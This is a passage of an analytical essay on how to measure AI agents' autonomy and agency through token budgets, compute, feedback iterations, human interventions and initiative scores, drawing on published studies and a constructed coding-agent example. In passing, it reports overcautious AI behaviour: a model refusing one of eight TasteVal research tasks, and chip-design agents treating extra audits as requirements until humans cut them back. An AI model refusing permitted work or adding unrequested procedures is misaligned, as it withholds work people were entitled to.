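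Results from other tests of reasoning effort are just as mixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 general tasks. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning budget more than doubled each model's output. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the success rate on web tasks rose from about 24% with a thinking budget of 256 tokens to 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384.

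McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, instead changed how many tokens in total a model could use before the evaluators stopped it. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are averages over the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens, upper end) | Raised to | Gain in percentage points |
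|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The scoring method favours large budgets. A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, so the extra guesses in a longer run can raise a model's score but never lower it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems. But extra guesses were available on HealthBench too, so they can't explain why the gains there were so much smaller.

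Cybersecurity tests show some of the largest effects. AISI found gains of up to 59% on simulated network attacks when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The joint exercise found that returns had flattened before one million tokens. One of its models often hit the token limit, but raising the limit did not help. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different models and tasks. Newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones in AISI's tests, while some agents in the joint exercise kept repeating the same command with the same arguments. A larger budget mostly helps agents that can recover from their mistakes.

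A fixed token cap can understate a model's capability. AISI estimates a time horizon for its cybersecurity tasks, defined here as the human completion time at which its statistical fit predicts 80% success. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI has kept the low cap for some purposes because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

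Token use and success sometimes rise together. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, Claude Opus 4.8 used the most tokens and had the best score, 20.6%. But GPT-5.5 reached about 14% with only 37,000 output tokens per task, so even on this test, ranking models by token use would not show how much each achieved with its tokens.

### TasteVal and the efficient researcher

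*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given result. It consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks on subjects such as curating training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, a chip common in AI research. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two to a task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

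The main result is a *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = chip hours the expert baseline needs ÷ chip hours the model needs, for the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean of these ratios over repeated runs and over tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because results varied widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The tasks had quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks.

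Experimental compute is a poor measure of agency because choosing experiments well reduces the compute needed. At a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 needs about 17 chip hours to reach a result that takes the expert 40, so the expert would score more than twice as high for choosing experiments less well. Total compute used per run is no better, because GPT-4, with a multiplier of only 0.03, could use the same 40 chip hours as Opus 5.5 and get the same score. If agency were measured by cost, the expert would be 32 times as agentic as Opus 5.5, since an average expert run cost $9,123 including salary, against $282 for Opus 5.5.

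The 40-hour budget counts chip hours spent on experiments and leaves out the model's own tokens, but the two can substitute for each other. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the older Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a fourth setup that kept it thinking while experiments ran. Its multiplier rose with the number of tokens it used. The fourth setup was 1.38 times as efficient with experiments as the highest ordinary setting, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, meaning no improvement, and it cost 53% more in total. If the gain is real, the same change makes the system look more agentic when measured by tokens but less agentic when measured by chip hours.

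Efficiency doesn't measure agency either. TasteVal tests one skill, choosing experiments, and a model could do that just as well if a person had to approve each one.

### Five million tokens and no action

Humanity's Last Exam provides a clean test, because McFadyen and colleagues gave the models only one tool on this benchmark, for submitting answers. In one condition, the models received an acknowledgement of each submission but weren't told whether the answer was right. A model could use up to five million tokens on a single question.

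For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives 10¹⁸ operations for those five million tokens. A coding agent that runs on the same model and uses one million tokens to read a project, repair it and test the repair needs a fifth as many operations. Ranking by compute therefore puts the model that answered one question above the agent that changed a working program. The script that deletes old log files every night ranks last, because it has used almost no compute in six years of running on its own.

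A token count doesn't measure planning, which Chai and Railton count among the capacities that make up agency. Long reasoning may well involve planning, but a system could also use five million tokens repeating arithmetic. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read the reasoning or check whether it changed what the system did. None of the five dimensions in Lassiter and Bent's survey is an amount of computation.

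### Training compute is a different quantity

Laws on AI also set thresholds for compute, but these apply to the operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with two for running the model, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. A model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. An agent built on that model would have to complete 60 million runs of a million tokens each to use as much compute.

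A training-compute threshold is a rough proxy for what a model could do, and regulators can apply it before anyone uses the model. However, it doesn't measure how much freedom or computation the model gets after training. In AISI's tests, one recent model had an estimated time horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around four hours with 50 million, although its training compute was the same.

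## Self-generated feedback iterations

A *feedback iteration* is one cycle in which a system acts, receives a result and uses it to choose its next action, with no human input in between. Unlike time and compute, the number of cycles does not increase while an agent waits for a tool or thinks without acting. An agent that waits 52 minutes for a compiler completes only one cycle in that time, and a faster compiler would not change the count. A model that spends five million tokens thinking about an exam question without using a tool completes none. However, deciding what counts as a cycle is harder than measuring time, and different counting rules give very different totals for the same run.

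### Acting, observing, evaluating, choosing

Suppose the agent repairing the sales report has just edited the code. Its next cycle has four parts:

1. Act: the model requests a run of the program's tests, and the scaffold runs them.
2. Observe: the scaffold appends the output to the prompt. One test has failed, because a weekly report now counts Mondays twice.
3. Evaluate: the model compares the output with the goal. The developer wanted correct reports, so the work isn't finished.
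4. Choose again: the model edits the weekly report instead of telling the developer that the repair is complete.

The model usually evaluates a result and chooses its next action in the same response, so the log has no separate entry for the evaluation. An analyst can see that a result came back but often has to infer whether the model used it.

Engineers would call this a closed loop. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) takes the term from control theory, where a closed-loop system receives its own outputs as inputs. An open-loop system can carry out a plan but can't change it in response to the results. A script that deletes old log files every night is open-loop. A thermostat is closed-loop because the heating it turns on warms the room, which then causes it to turn the heating off.

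A language model also receives its own output as input, since each token it generates is added to the text it uses to predict the next one. Under a literal reading of the control-theory definition, generating a short poem would count as hundreds of iterations. In a comment on Worley's post, Reynolds proposes a stricter definition, in which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the output against some objective goes back into the input. Otherwise the system is merely *autoregressive*, meaning it predicts each item from the ones before it.

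Models that reason at length are harder to classify, because they often write that a step looks wrong and then redo it. This evaluation arguably satisfies Reynolds's definition, but it isn't a feedback iteration in the sense used here, because the model hasn't acted on anything outside itself or received a result. A model with a wrong assumption about how a program handles dates may repeat the mistake when it checks its own work, whereas the output of a test doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

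A tool call can also return a result without useful feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues only acknowledged each exam answer, a model could have submitted fifty answers without learning anything about them.

### One run, five counts

The constructed transcript below starts when the developer asks for the repair. In step 3, the agent starts two subagents. Subagent A finds out which past reports are wrong, and subagent B looks for other code with the same fault.

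| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files, searches for "month end" and opens the project notes | The names of two relevant files | 3 |
| 2 | Opens both files | The monthly report compares dates with "before" | 2 |
| 3 | Starts subagents A and B | A, after four calls in sequence: all past monthly reports are wrong. B, after two: the weekly report uses the same comparison | 2, plus 6 by the subagents |
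| 4 | Changes both reports with one edit | Confirmation | 1 |
| 5 | Runs the tests | The weekly report counts Mondays twice | 1 |
| 6 | Undoes the change to the weekly report | Confirmation | 1 |
| 7 | Runs the tests again | All tests pass | 1 |
| 8 | Tells the developer what it did | Nothing; the turn ends | 0 |

Five counting rules give five different totals:

| What the rule counts | Total | Where the total comes from |
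|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 17 | 11 by the main agent, 6 by the subagents |
| Cycles | 13 | 7 by the main agent, 6 by the subagents |
| Longest chain of dependent steps | 11 | 7 by the main agent, 4 by subagent A |
| Subgoals the agent set itself | 3 | The two subagents' assignments and the correction in step 6 |
| Cycles whose result changed the plan | 2 | Steps 3 and 5 |

Tool calls are the easiest to count because scaffolds log them. But the three calls in step 1 went out together, so the model chose all of them before seeing any results. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of transcripts from agents developing scientific ideas, responses with tool calls contained 3.27 of them on average, so counting calls gives about three times as many iterations as counting cycles.

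*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) counts something very close to cycles in 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. A *step* is one response by the model together with any tool calls it makes, and a step is *tool-initiated* if a tool result triggered it. The paper's totals give averages of 1.34 tool calls per step for Codex and 1.01 for Claude Code, so the comparison between the two products depends on whether calls or steps are counted. The count of tool-initiated steps includes some human input, because if a user sends a message while the agent is working, the scaffold delivers it with the next tool result and the step still counts as tool-initiated.

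Counting only results that changed the plan seems closest to the idea of feedback, but it leaves out successful checks. In step 7, the tests passed and the agent finished as planned. If they had failed, it would presumably have kept working, so the result affected what it did next. An analyst applying the rule properly has to judge what the agent would have done given a different result, which a log doesn't record.

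Counting subgoals measures initiative more than feedback, because an agent could list ten tasks at the start and work through them without looking at any of the results.

### Subagents and nested loops

In step 3, one cycle of the main agent contains six cycles of its subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product that works this way. A lead agent assigns parts of a question to subagents, each of which runs its own search loop, and waits for all of them to report before it continues. The lead agent's instructions suggest one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. At the upper end, the subagents make 60 calls in total, though none makes more than 15.

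The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a formula for the longest chain, which it calls *critical steps*:

critical steps = Σₜ ( *S*main,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*sub,ᵢ,ₜ )

The formula divides a run into stages, numbered *t*. In each stage the main agent takes *S*main steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. Only the subagent with the most steps adds to the total, because the main agent must wait for it. The sales-report run has seven stages with tool calls, and the longer of its two subagent branches has four steps, so the total is 7 + 4 = 11. *MS-Eval* (2026) points out that the formula gives the ordinary number of sequential steps for a single agent, so it can be used to compare one agent with a team.

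Adding up the steps in all branches can give a much higher count than taking only the longest branch. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the model can direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on a single task. If 100 subagents split 1,500 calls equally and each made its calls one at a time, the first method would count 1,500 steps and the second would count 15.

Adding up the steps in every branch better shows how much a system did without a person. A hundred subagents can each delete the wrong file, even if none of them takes more than 15 steps. The longest chain is more useful for estimating how many later decisions one mistake could affect.

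The sum is also easier to inflate. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, it rewarded the main agent for subtasks its subagents finished, to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the agent starts many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) warns that redundant subagents can also inflate measures of parallel speedup, and reports speedup together with answer quality and total tokens. Ten subagents that do identical work add no more critical steps than one would, but a single subagent that repeats work without making progress can still add critical steps.

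Iteration limits raise the same question. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold in which each subagent has its own iteration limit. If a main agent and five subagents each had a limit of 50 iterations, they could run 300 in total.

### How many steps agents take

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents in many industries between July and October 2025. The table compares figures from both studies with those from TraceLab.

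| Source | What it counts | Typical number | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool-initiated steps per request | Median 1, mean 7.8 | About 1% of requests exceed 86 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls per request | Median 2, mean 10.8 | About 1% of requests exceed 113 |
| Anthropic | Actions per prompt | Mean of about 10 | Sometimes over 100 |
| Pan and colleagues | Steps before a person intervenes | Fewer than 5 in 47% of systems | More than 10 in 32% of systems |

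The means in the coding data mostly reflect a minority of long runs. Half of the requests in TraceLab led to one tool-initiated step or none. A later count from a larger version of the dataset, in SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?*, has a lower mean of 6.7 but the same median. The 43 developers included the researchers, who study systems for running AI models and are not typical users. Still, the group's mean of 10.8 tool calls is close to the figure of about 10 actions that Anthropic found in a far larger group.

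The number of steps depends on the user as well as the agent. Anthropic used Claude to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions, and an expert's to about 12. Much of that difference seems to come from other factors, such as the kind of work. After adjusting for the work, the model family and several other factors, Anthropic found that each additional level of expertise added about 9% to the number of actions. This compounds to about 41% from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

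The survey figures are harder to interpret as feedback. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and in 16 cases the designers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals makes its own choices within each task, but it always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Research prototypes in the survey ran for more steps than deployed systems.

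Session totals are larger because people send several requests. At a workshop for curators of biological data, described in *Agents for Everyone* (2026), Claude Code made about 38 tool calls per session. One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark, took over 1,000 agent steps but included 27 user messages, or about one for every 37 steps. Splitting a log at its user messages can also introduce errors, because scaffolds insert their own reminders and instructions, which may look like user input.

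In benchmark transcripts, models using the same scaffold can differ in how many steps they take. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) had three models assess possible security problems in research software, with up to 12 steps for each problem. GPT-5.6 used 2.35 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 used 2.49. GLM-5.2 used 1.01, because it almost always answered without calling a tool. By contrast, most of the agents in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) tended to use every step available. They spent most of those steps reading files and ran the program that checks their repairs only two or three times per task, so only a few of their cycles tested the work against the goal.

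### Decisions that no person made

The main argument for this measure is that in each iteration the agent makes a decision that a person would otherwise have had to make. The developer with the faulty sales report wrote one sentence, and the agent then decided which files to open, whether to look for the same fault elsewhere, and what to do when a test failed.

Some evidence suggests that the number of actions an agent takes per prompt tracks who is deciding. Anthropic had Claude identify the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or the agent. The agent took about 8 actions per prompt where users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 where the agent made over 80% of the decisions about what to do. The two measures agree, as convergent validity requires, though the attribution of decisions depends on Claude's reading of the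 transcripts.

A second argument is that errors can build up, because a mistake in one cycle becomes part of the input to the next. Anthropic reports that one failed step can send its research agents down an entirely different path. In simple models of this process, the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Agents can also drift without making an obvious mistake. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes agents that developed algorithms for designing computer chips and sometimes treated another audit as a requirement for continuing the research. In one project, 4 of the 16 human interventions selected for study cut back on reviews or procedures. A single extra audit may well be sensible, and audits become a problem only when they displace the research.

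But feedback also lets an agent correct its errors, so a longer run isn't necessarily riskier. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can work with 3D scenes, includes three illustrative runs. One agent edited its code six times but never checked how the scene looked, so it stopped at step 8 with serious errors. Another made an early coding error, checked the scene four times and stopped at step 19, having found all the movable objects. The third ran into 12 tool errors and, despite checking the scene 13 times, used all 80 steps without finding any of those objects.

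### One step can replace twenty

An agent's iteration count can fall without any change in what it achieves. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within their budgets. Normally the model looks up one employee, receives the result and requests the next, which takes 20 iterations. With programmatic calling, the model writes one script that performs all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent, so it completes one iteration instead of 20.

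This works because the lookups don't depend on one another. If the model must process each result before choosing the next call, a script can't replace the round trips. On a customer-service benchmark with one or two sequential calls per turn, programmatic calling left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that many consecutive calls in agents' logs are independent and could be sent together. The longest chain of *dependent* steps is therefore less sensitive to the scaffold than the other totals, provided the analyst checks which steps depend on earlier ones.

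Scripts can contain their own feedback loops. In another of Anthropic's examples, a script checks several servers in turn and stops at the first healthy one. Each result determines the next action with no human input, but the model doesn't see the intermediate results, so counting the model's steps leaves out these cycles. Including them would mean including the thermostat's cycles too. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute completes 1,440 cycles a day, far more than most coding agents, but it only switches the heating on or off.

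According to *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), Claude Code may record one model response as several log entries, while a similar tool called OpenCode keeps the same information in one place. Counting entries will therefore show a difference between the two even if the agents behave identically.

More capable agents may also need fewer steps. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) allows for this by dividing the agent's steps by the number a practised person needs. An agent that takes 30 steps where the person takes 10 has a ratio of 3. A related measure that Lassiter and Bent describe comes from navigation research. It averages, over all attempts,

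*S* × *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*)

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest route, and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that succeeds by a route three times too long scores one third. These ratios correct for wasted steps, but they measure efficiency. An agent that takes the best route scores 1 whether it needed ten steps or a thousand, so the score no longer reflects how many decisions it made.

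A count of steps also doesn't reflect the stakes, since opening a file and emailing every customer each count as one step. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible, but that average doesn't show how many irreversible calls a given agent makes. An agent that only reads files would make none, while another agent's first call might be irreversible. Weighting each call by its risk would help, and Anthropic did give calls risk scores, but scoring calls one at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking calls that together do damage.

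### An agent stuck on a failed command

Suppose an agent tries to install a software package but misspells its name. It runs the same command 200 times, and each time it gets an error saying that no such package exists. The run contains 200 tool calls, 200 cycles and a chain of 200 steps, compared with 17, 13 and 11 for the sales-report repair, so the stuck agent scores higher on all three rules. It scores zero on the other two rules because it set itself no subgoals and no result changed its plan.

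Deployed agents also behave like this, though not usually for a whole night. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and from OpenClaw, an agent for general tasks. Their list of recurring faults includes "unchanged retries after failure". They cut off recorded sessions just before a deployed agent went wrong and had nine other models produce the next response. The average pass rate was 0.6% on tests of whether a model would inspect the log of a failed job before continuing. Min and colleagues deliberately chose moments at which an agent had made this mistake, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents skip the log in general.

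The simplest remedy is to leave out exact repeats of a tool call, but the number of repeats depends partly on the scaffold. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared tool interfaces for office tasks. On one benchmark, 16.2% of calls were exact repeats when agents had only specialised tools, compared with 4.0% when they could also use a command line. This is possibly because the command line lets an agent bundle several repetitions into one call, which hides them from the count.

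Some repeats are also useful. The sales-report agent ran the same tests in steps 5 and 7, but it had changed the code in between, so the second run provided new information. An agent waiting for a long job to finish may reasonably repeat the same query until the answer changes. A better rule would be based on whether the *result* provides new information.

Information theory can measure this. A result to which an observer gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so less likely results carry more. Suppose the observer starts with no idea whether the installation will work and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another failure after *k* failures in a row as (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). The first failure then carries 1 bit, the second about 0.58, and the 200th about 0.007. The total for *n* failures is log₂(*n* + 1), so going from 20 failures to 200 raises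 it only from about 4.4 bits to 7.7.

This measure has problems too. A command that prints random numbers keeps producing surprising results that don't help with the task. If the observer thought a test was 95% likely to pass, a pass carries only 0.07 bits, even if the agent would have changed its approach after a failure. An agent can also receive information without using it, as the stuck agent did with the first error message, which showed that the package did not exist.

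A cruder but perhaps more practical rule is to ignore a cycle if the agent repeats a call, has changed nothing since the last attempt, and gets the same result. This reduces the stuck agent's count from 200 to 1 and leaves the sales-report agent's count at 13. The rule would still count every cycle of an agent that tried 200 different misspellings, although each failure would rule out one name.

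## Human intervention and initiative

Another family of measures counts *interventions*, meaning any human approval, correction, answer or interruption after the work has started. For example, a developer who glanced at the screen would probably have stopped the agent with the misspelled package name after three or four errors. Intervention counts are closer to the definition of autonomy than minutes, tokens or cycles are, because they record human involvement directly. But a log of interventions contains only what people did, so a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the person read the command.

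### Five measures of one session

Suppose the online shop's developer gives the coding agent four jobs in one session, and the agent finishes all of them, running 40 commands. The settings let 30 run automatically, and the developer approves the other 10 one at a time, all during the first three jobs. On the second job, the agent asks which of two repairs to make. On the third, the developer interrupts because the agent is editing the wrong file. The question and the interruption each end a turn, so the session has six turns instead of four.

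| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | Approvals, corrections, answers and interruptions ÷ sessions | 12 |
| Share of actions approved automatically | Commands that ran without a prompt ÷ all commands | 75% |
| Interruptions per turn | Turns the user cut short ÷ all turns | 17% |
| Share of tasks finished unaided | Tasks completed with no intervention ÷ tasks attempted | 25% |
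| Share of work the AI leads | Work in which the AI takes the leading part ÷ all work | Depends on a rater's judgement |

Small changes in definition change these figures. If the developer's second, third and fourth requests count as interventions, the first figure is 15. The automatic approval rate is 75% when measured by command, but this session would not be included in a count of sessions with full automatic approval.

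The share of tasks finished unaided depends on capability as well as autonomy, because the agent has to succeed. In a test where nobody may help, the share equals the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The share therefore also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent with those two success rates would finish 52% of an even mix unaided, but only 36% if four fifths of the tasks were inference code.

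### Fewer interventions, more interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, a drop of 39%. How to interpret this drop depends on how many actions each session contained. If sessions shrank from 100 actions to 50, the rate per 100 actions would have risen from 5.4 to 6.6. If sessions grew, the rate per action fell by more than 39%.

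More experienced users chose full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

The staff and customer figures are compatible because people can interrupt more often while intervening less overall. For example, someone who used to approve five commands a session and never interrupted might now approve none and interrupt every second session. Their interventions would fall from 5 to 0.5 per session.

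It is less clear whether experience causes these changes. The customer data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people learning that they can change this setting. Following the same users over time would help distinguish growing trust from differences between users.

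### Why approval and interruption can rise together

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. When they approve each command, they can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. If they approve everything in advance, they have to catch mistakes while the agent is working.

Suppose an agent starts to do something wrong in 10 of every 100 turns. A user who checks each command refuses all ten. The same user then switches to automatic approval, notices eight of the ten mistakes and interrupts. Interruptions have gone from 0% to 8% of turns, although the user now corrects slightly fewer mistakes. (This assumes that the analyst doesn't count a refusal as an interruption.)

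The switch could explain the whole increase only if it had a very large effect. Let *a* be the interruption rate in turns with full automatic approval and *b* the rate in other turns. If both rates are the same for new and experienced users, and sessions contain similar numbers of turns, then approximately:

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *b* = 1%, so users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. That is possible, but other causes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in and may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

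Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% figure also applies to experienced users, they correct the agent or fill in context in only about 3% of turns. The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that users watch the agent at least part of the time, but weaker evidence that they check its work carefully.

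The pattern may not extend beyond programming. Developers can test code and compare versions before release. But Anthropic expects that the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Claude as the judge

Anthropic can't follow whole sessions on its public API, so it had Claude rate 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently.

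On average, cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7, and retrieving patients' medical records at users' request scored 3.2. But routine checks on whether a system was still running scored 8.0, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, so a task can score high without being difficult or requiring much planning. That is reasonable for a measure of autonomy, since the script that deletes old log files also runs without human help, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of agency as a whole.

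Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so it could consider circumstances that Anthropic hadn't anticipated, but for the same reason a single score means little on its own. Claude could see the conversation around a call but not what happened afterwards, when an employee might have reviewed every result. It also couldn't always tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. The sampling also favours busy agents. Any given call in the sample is 100 times as likely to come from an agent that makes 1,000 calls as from one that makes ten.

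Claude also judged whether a person was involved in each call. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the difference arises because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

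These percentages are upper bounds. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude was nearly always correct when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating it.

Correcting this error could leave the gap between 87% and 67% in place or even widen it. If Claude wrongly saw a person in a quarter of all unsupervised calls, the true figures would be about 83% and 56%. The error would explain the gap only if it were concentrated in simple tasks. If the true figure were 67% for both groups, Claude would have had to misjudge about 61% of the unsupervised simple calls and none of the complex ones. Moderating a message is a simple task, so it is plausible that the error was more common in simple tasks, but a difference that large seems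 unlikely.

### Initiative and consultation

*Initiative* is the extent to which an agent decides what to do. An agent can work through fifty instructions without human intervention and still have chosen none of the work. In a typical Claude Code session, according to Anthropic's June 2026 study, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

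Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, put initiative into a formula. Their framework, published in July for companies that use agents in supply chains, takes the task as its unit and has two rates:

initiative rate: IR = *N*ᵢ / *N*

consultation rate: CR = *N*c / *N*

Here *N* is the number of tasks the agent could carry out, *N*ᵢ is the number it generated itself, and *N*c is the number on which it needed to consult someone for information, a preference or approval. A weighted average gives the autonomy score:

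AS = *w*₁ × IR + *w*₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, so the score also runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent has ten tasks. Its manager assigned three, and the agent created the other seven by breaking those down. It consults the manager on two of the ten. Then IR = 0.7, CR = 0.2, and with equal weights AS = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75.

If the agent divides the same work into 17 tasks of its own instead of seven, the total number of tasks is 20. With the same two consultations, IR rises to 0.85, CR falls to 0.1 and AS rises to 0.875, even though the manager has no less control than before. Comparing two agents on this score therefore requires a common rule for what counts as one task.

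The weights can also reverse a ranking. With equal weights, the log script scores 0.5, because it generates no tasks and consults nobody. An agent that creates nine of its ten tasks but asks about all ten scores 0.45. If initiative has a weight of 0.8, the script falls to 0.2 and the agent rises to 0.72. Trumpler and colleagues intend the weights to vary with the setting, and suggest putting more weight on decision control where safety is critical. However, scores calculated with different weights are not comparable.

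A test of the score used the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with delays. A language model ran each company. The prompts ranged from telling the model that the user should drive all decisions to telling it to work entirely independently. Across 240 runs, scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83. One likely reason is that each agent started with three fixed goals meant to encourage it to create subtasks, and every subtask raises the initiative rate.

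The link between autonomy and cost was weak and depended on a company's position in the supply chain. An autonomy score 0.1 higher was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer, while the results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. This fits the definitions, but the experiment varied the prompts and the companies' positions in the chain, so comparing models of different ability would be a more direct test.

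### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), instead gives the starting point as 1% in March.

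The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. It builds on Epoch's six-category list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch aimed to show which parts of the work a measurement covers, so that analysts don't generalise from whatever is easiest to measure.

"Led" is a middle grade, between "collaborated" and "fully autonomous". According to Soni, in a single month Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, led 26% of it and did none of it fully autonomously. AI's reported share of the research could therefore range from nothing to more than 90%, depending on the grade used.

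The share also depends on how the rater weights different pieces of work. If Claude leads nine routine analyses and a person leads the one decision about which model to train, Claude leads 90% of the work by number of tasks, but only 50% by time if the decision took as many hours as the nine analyses together. A model that rates the work from written records may also miss decisions people made aloud. A researcher who chooses a direction in a meeting and later types "go ahead" could appear to be following Claude's lead.

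Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. METR's evaluators had unusually good access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI speeds up research, not how much it leads. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor measures like the 26%.

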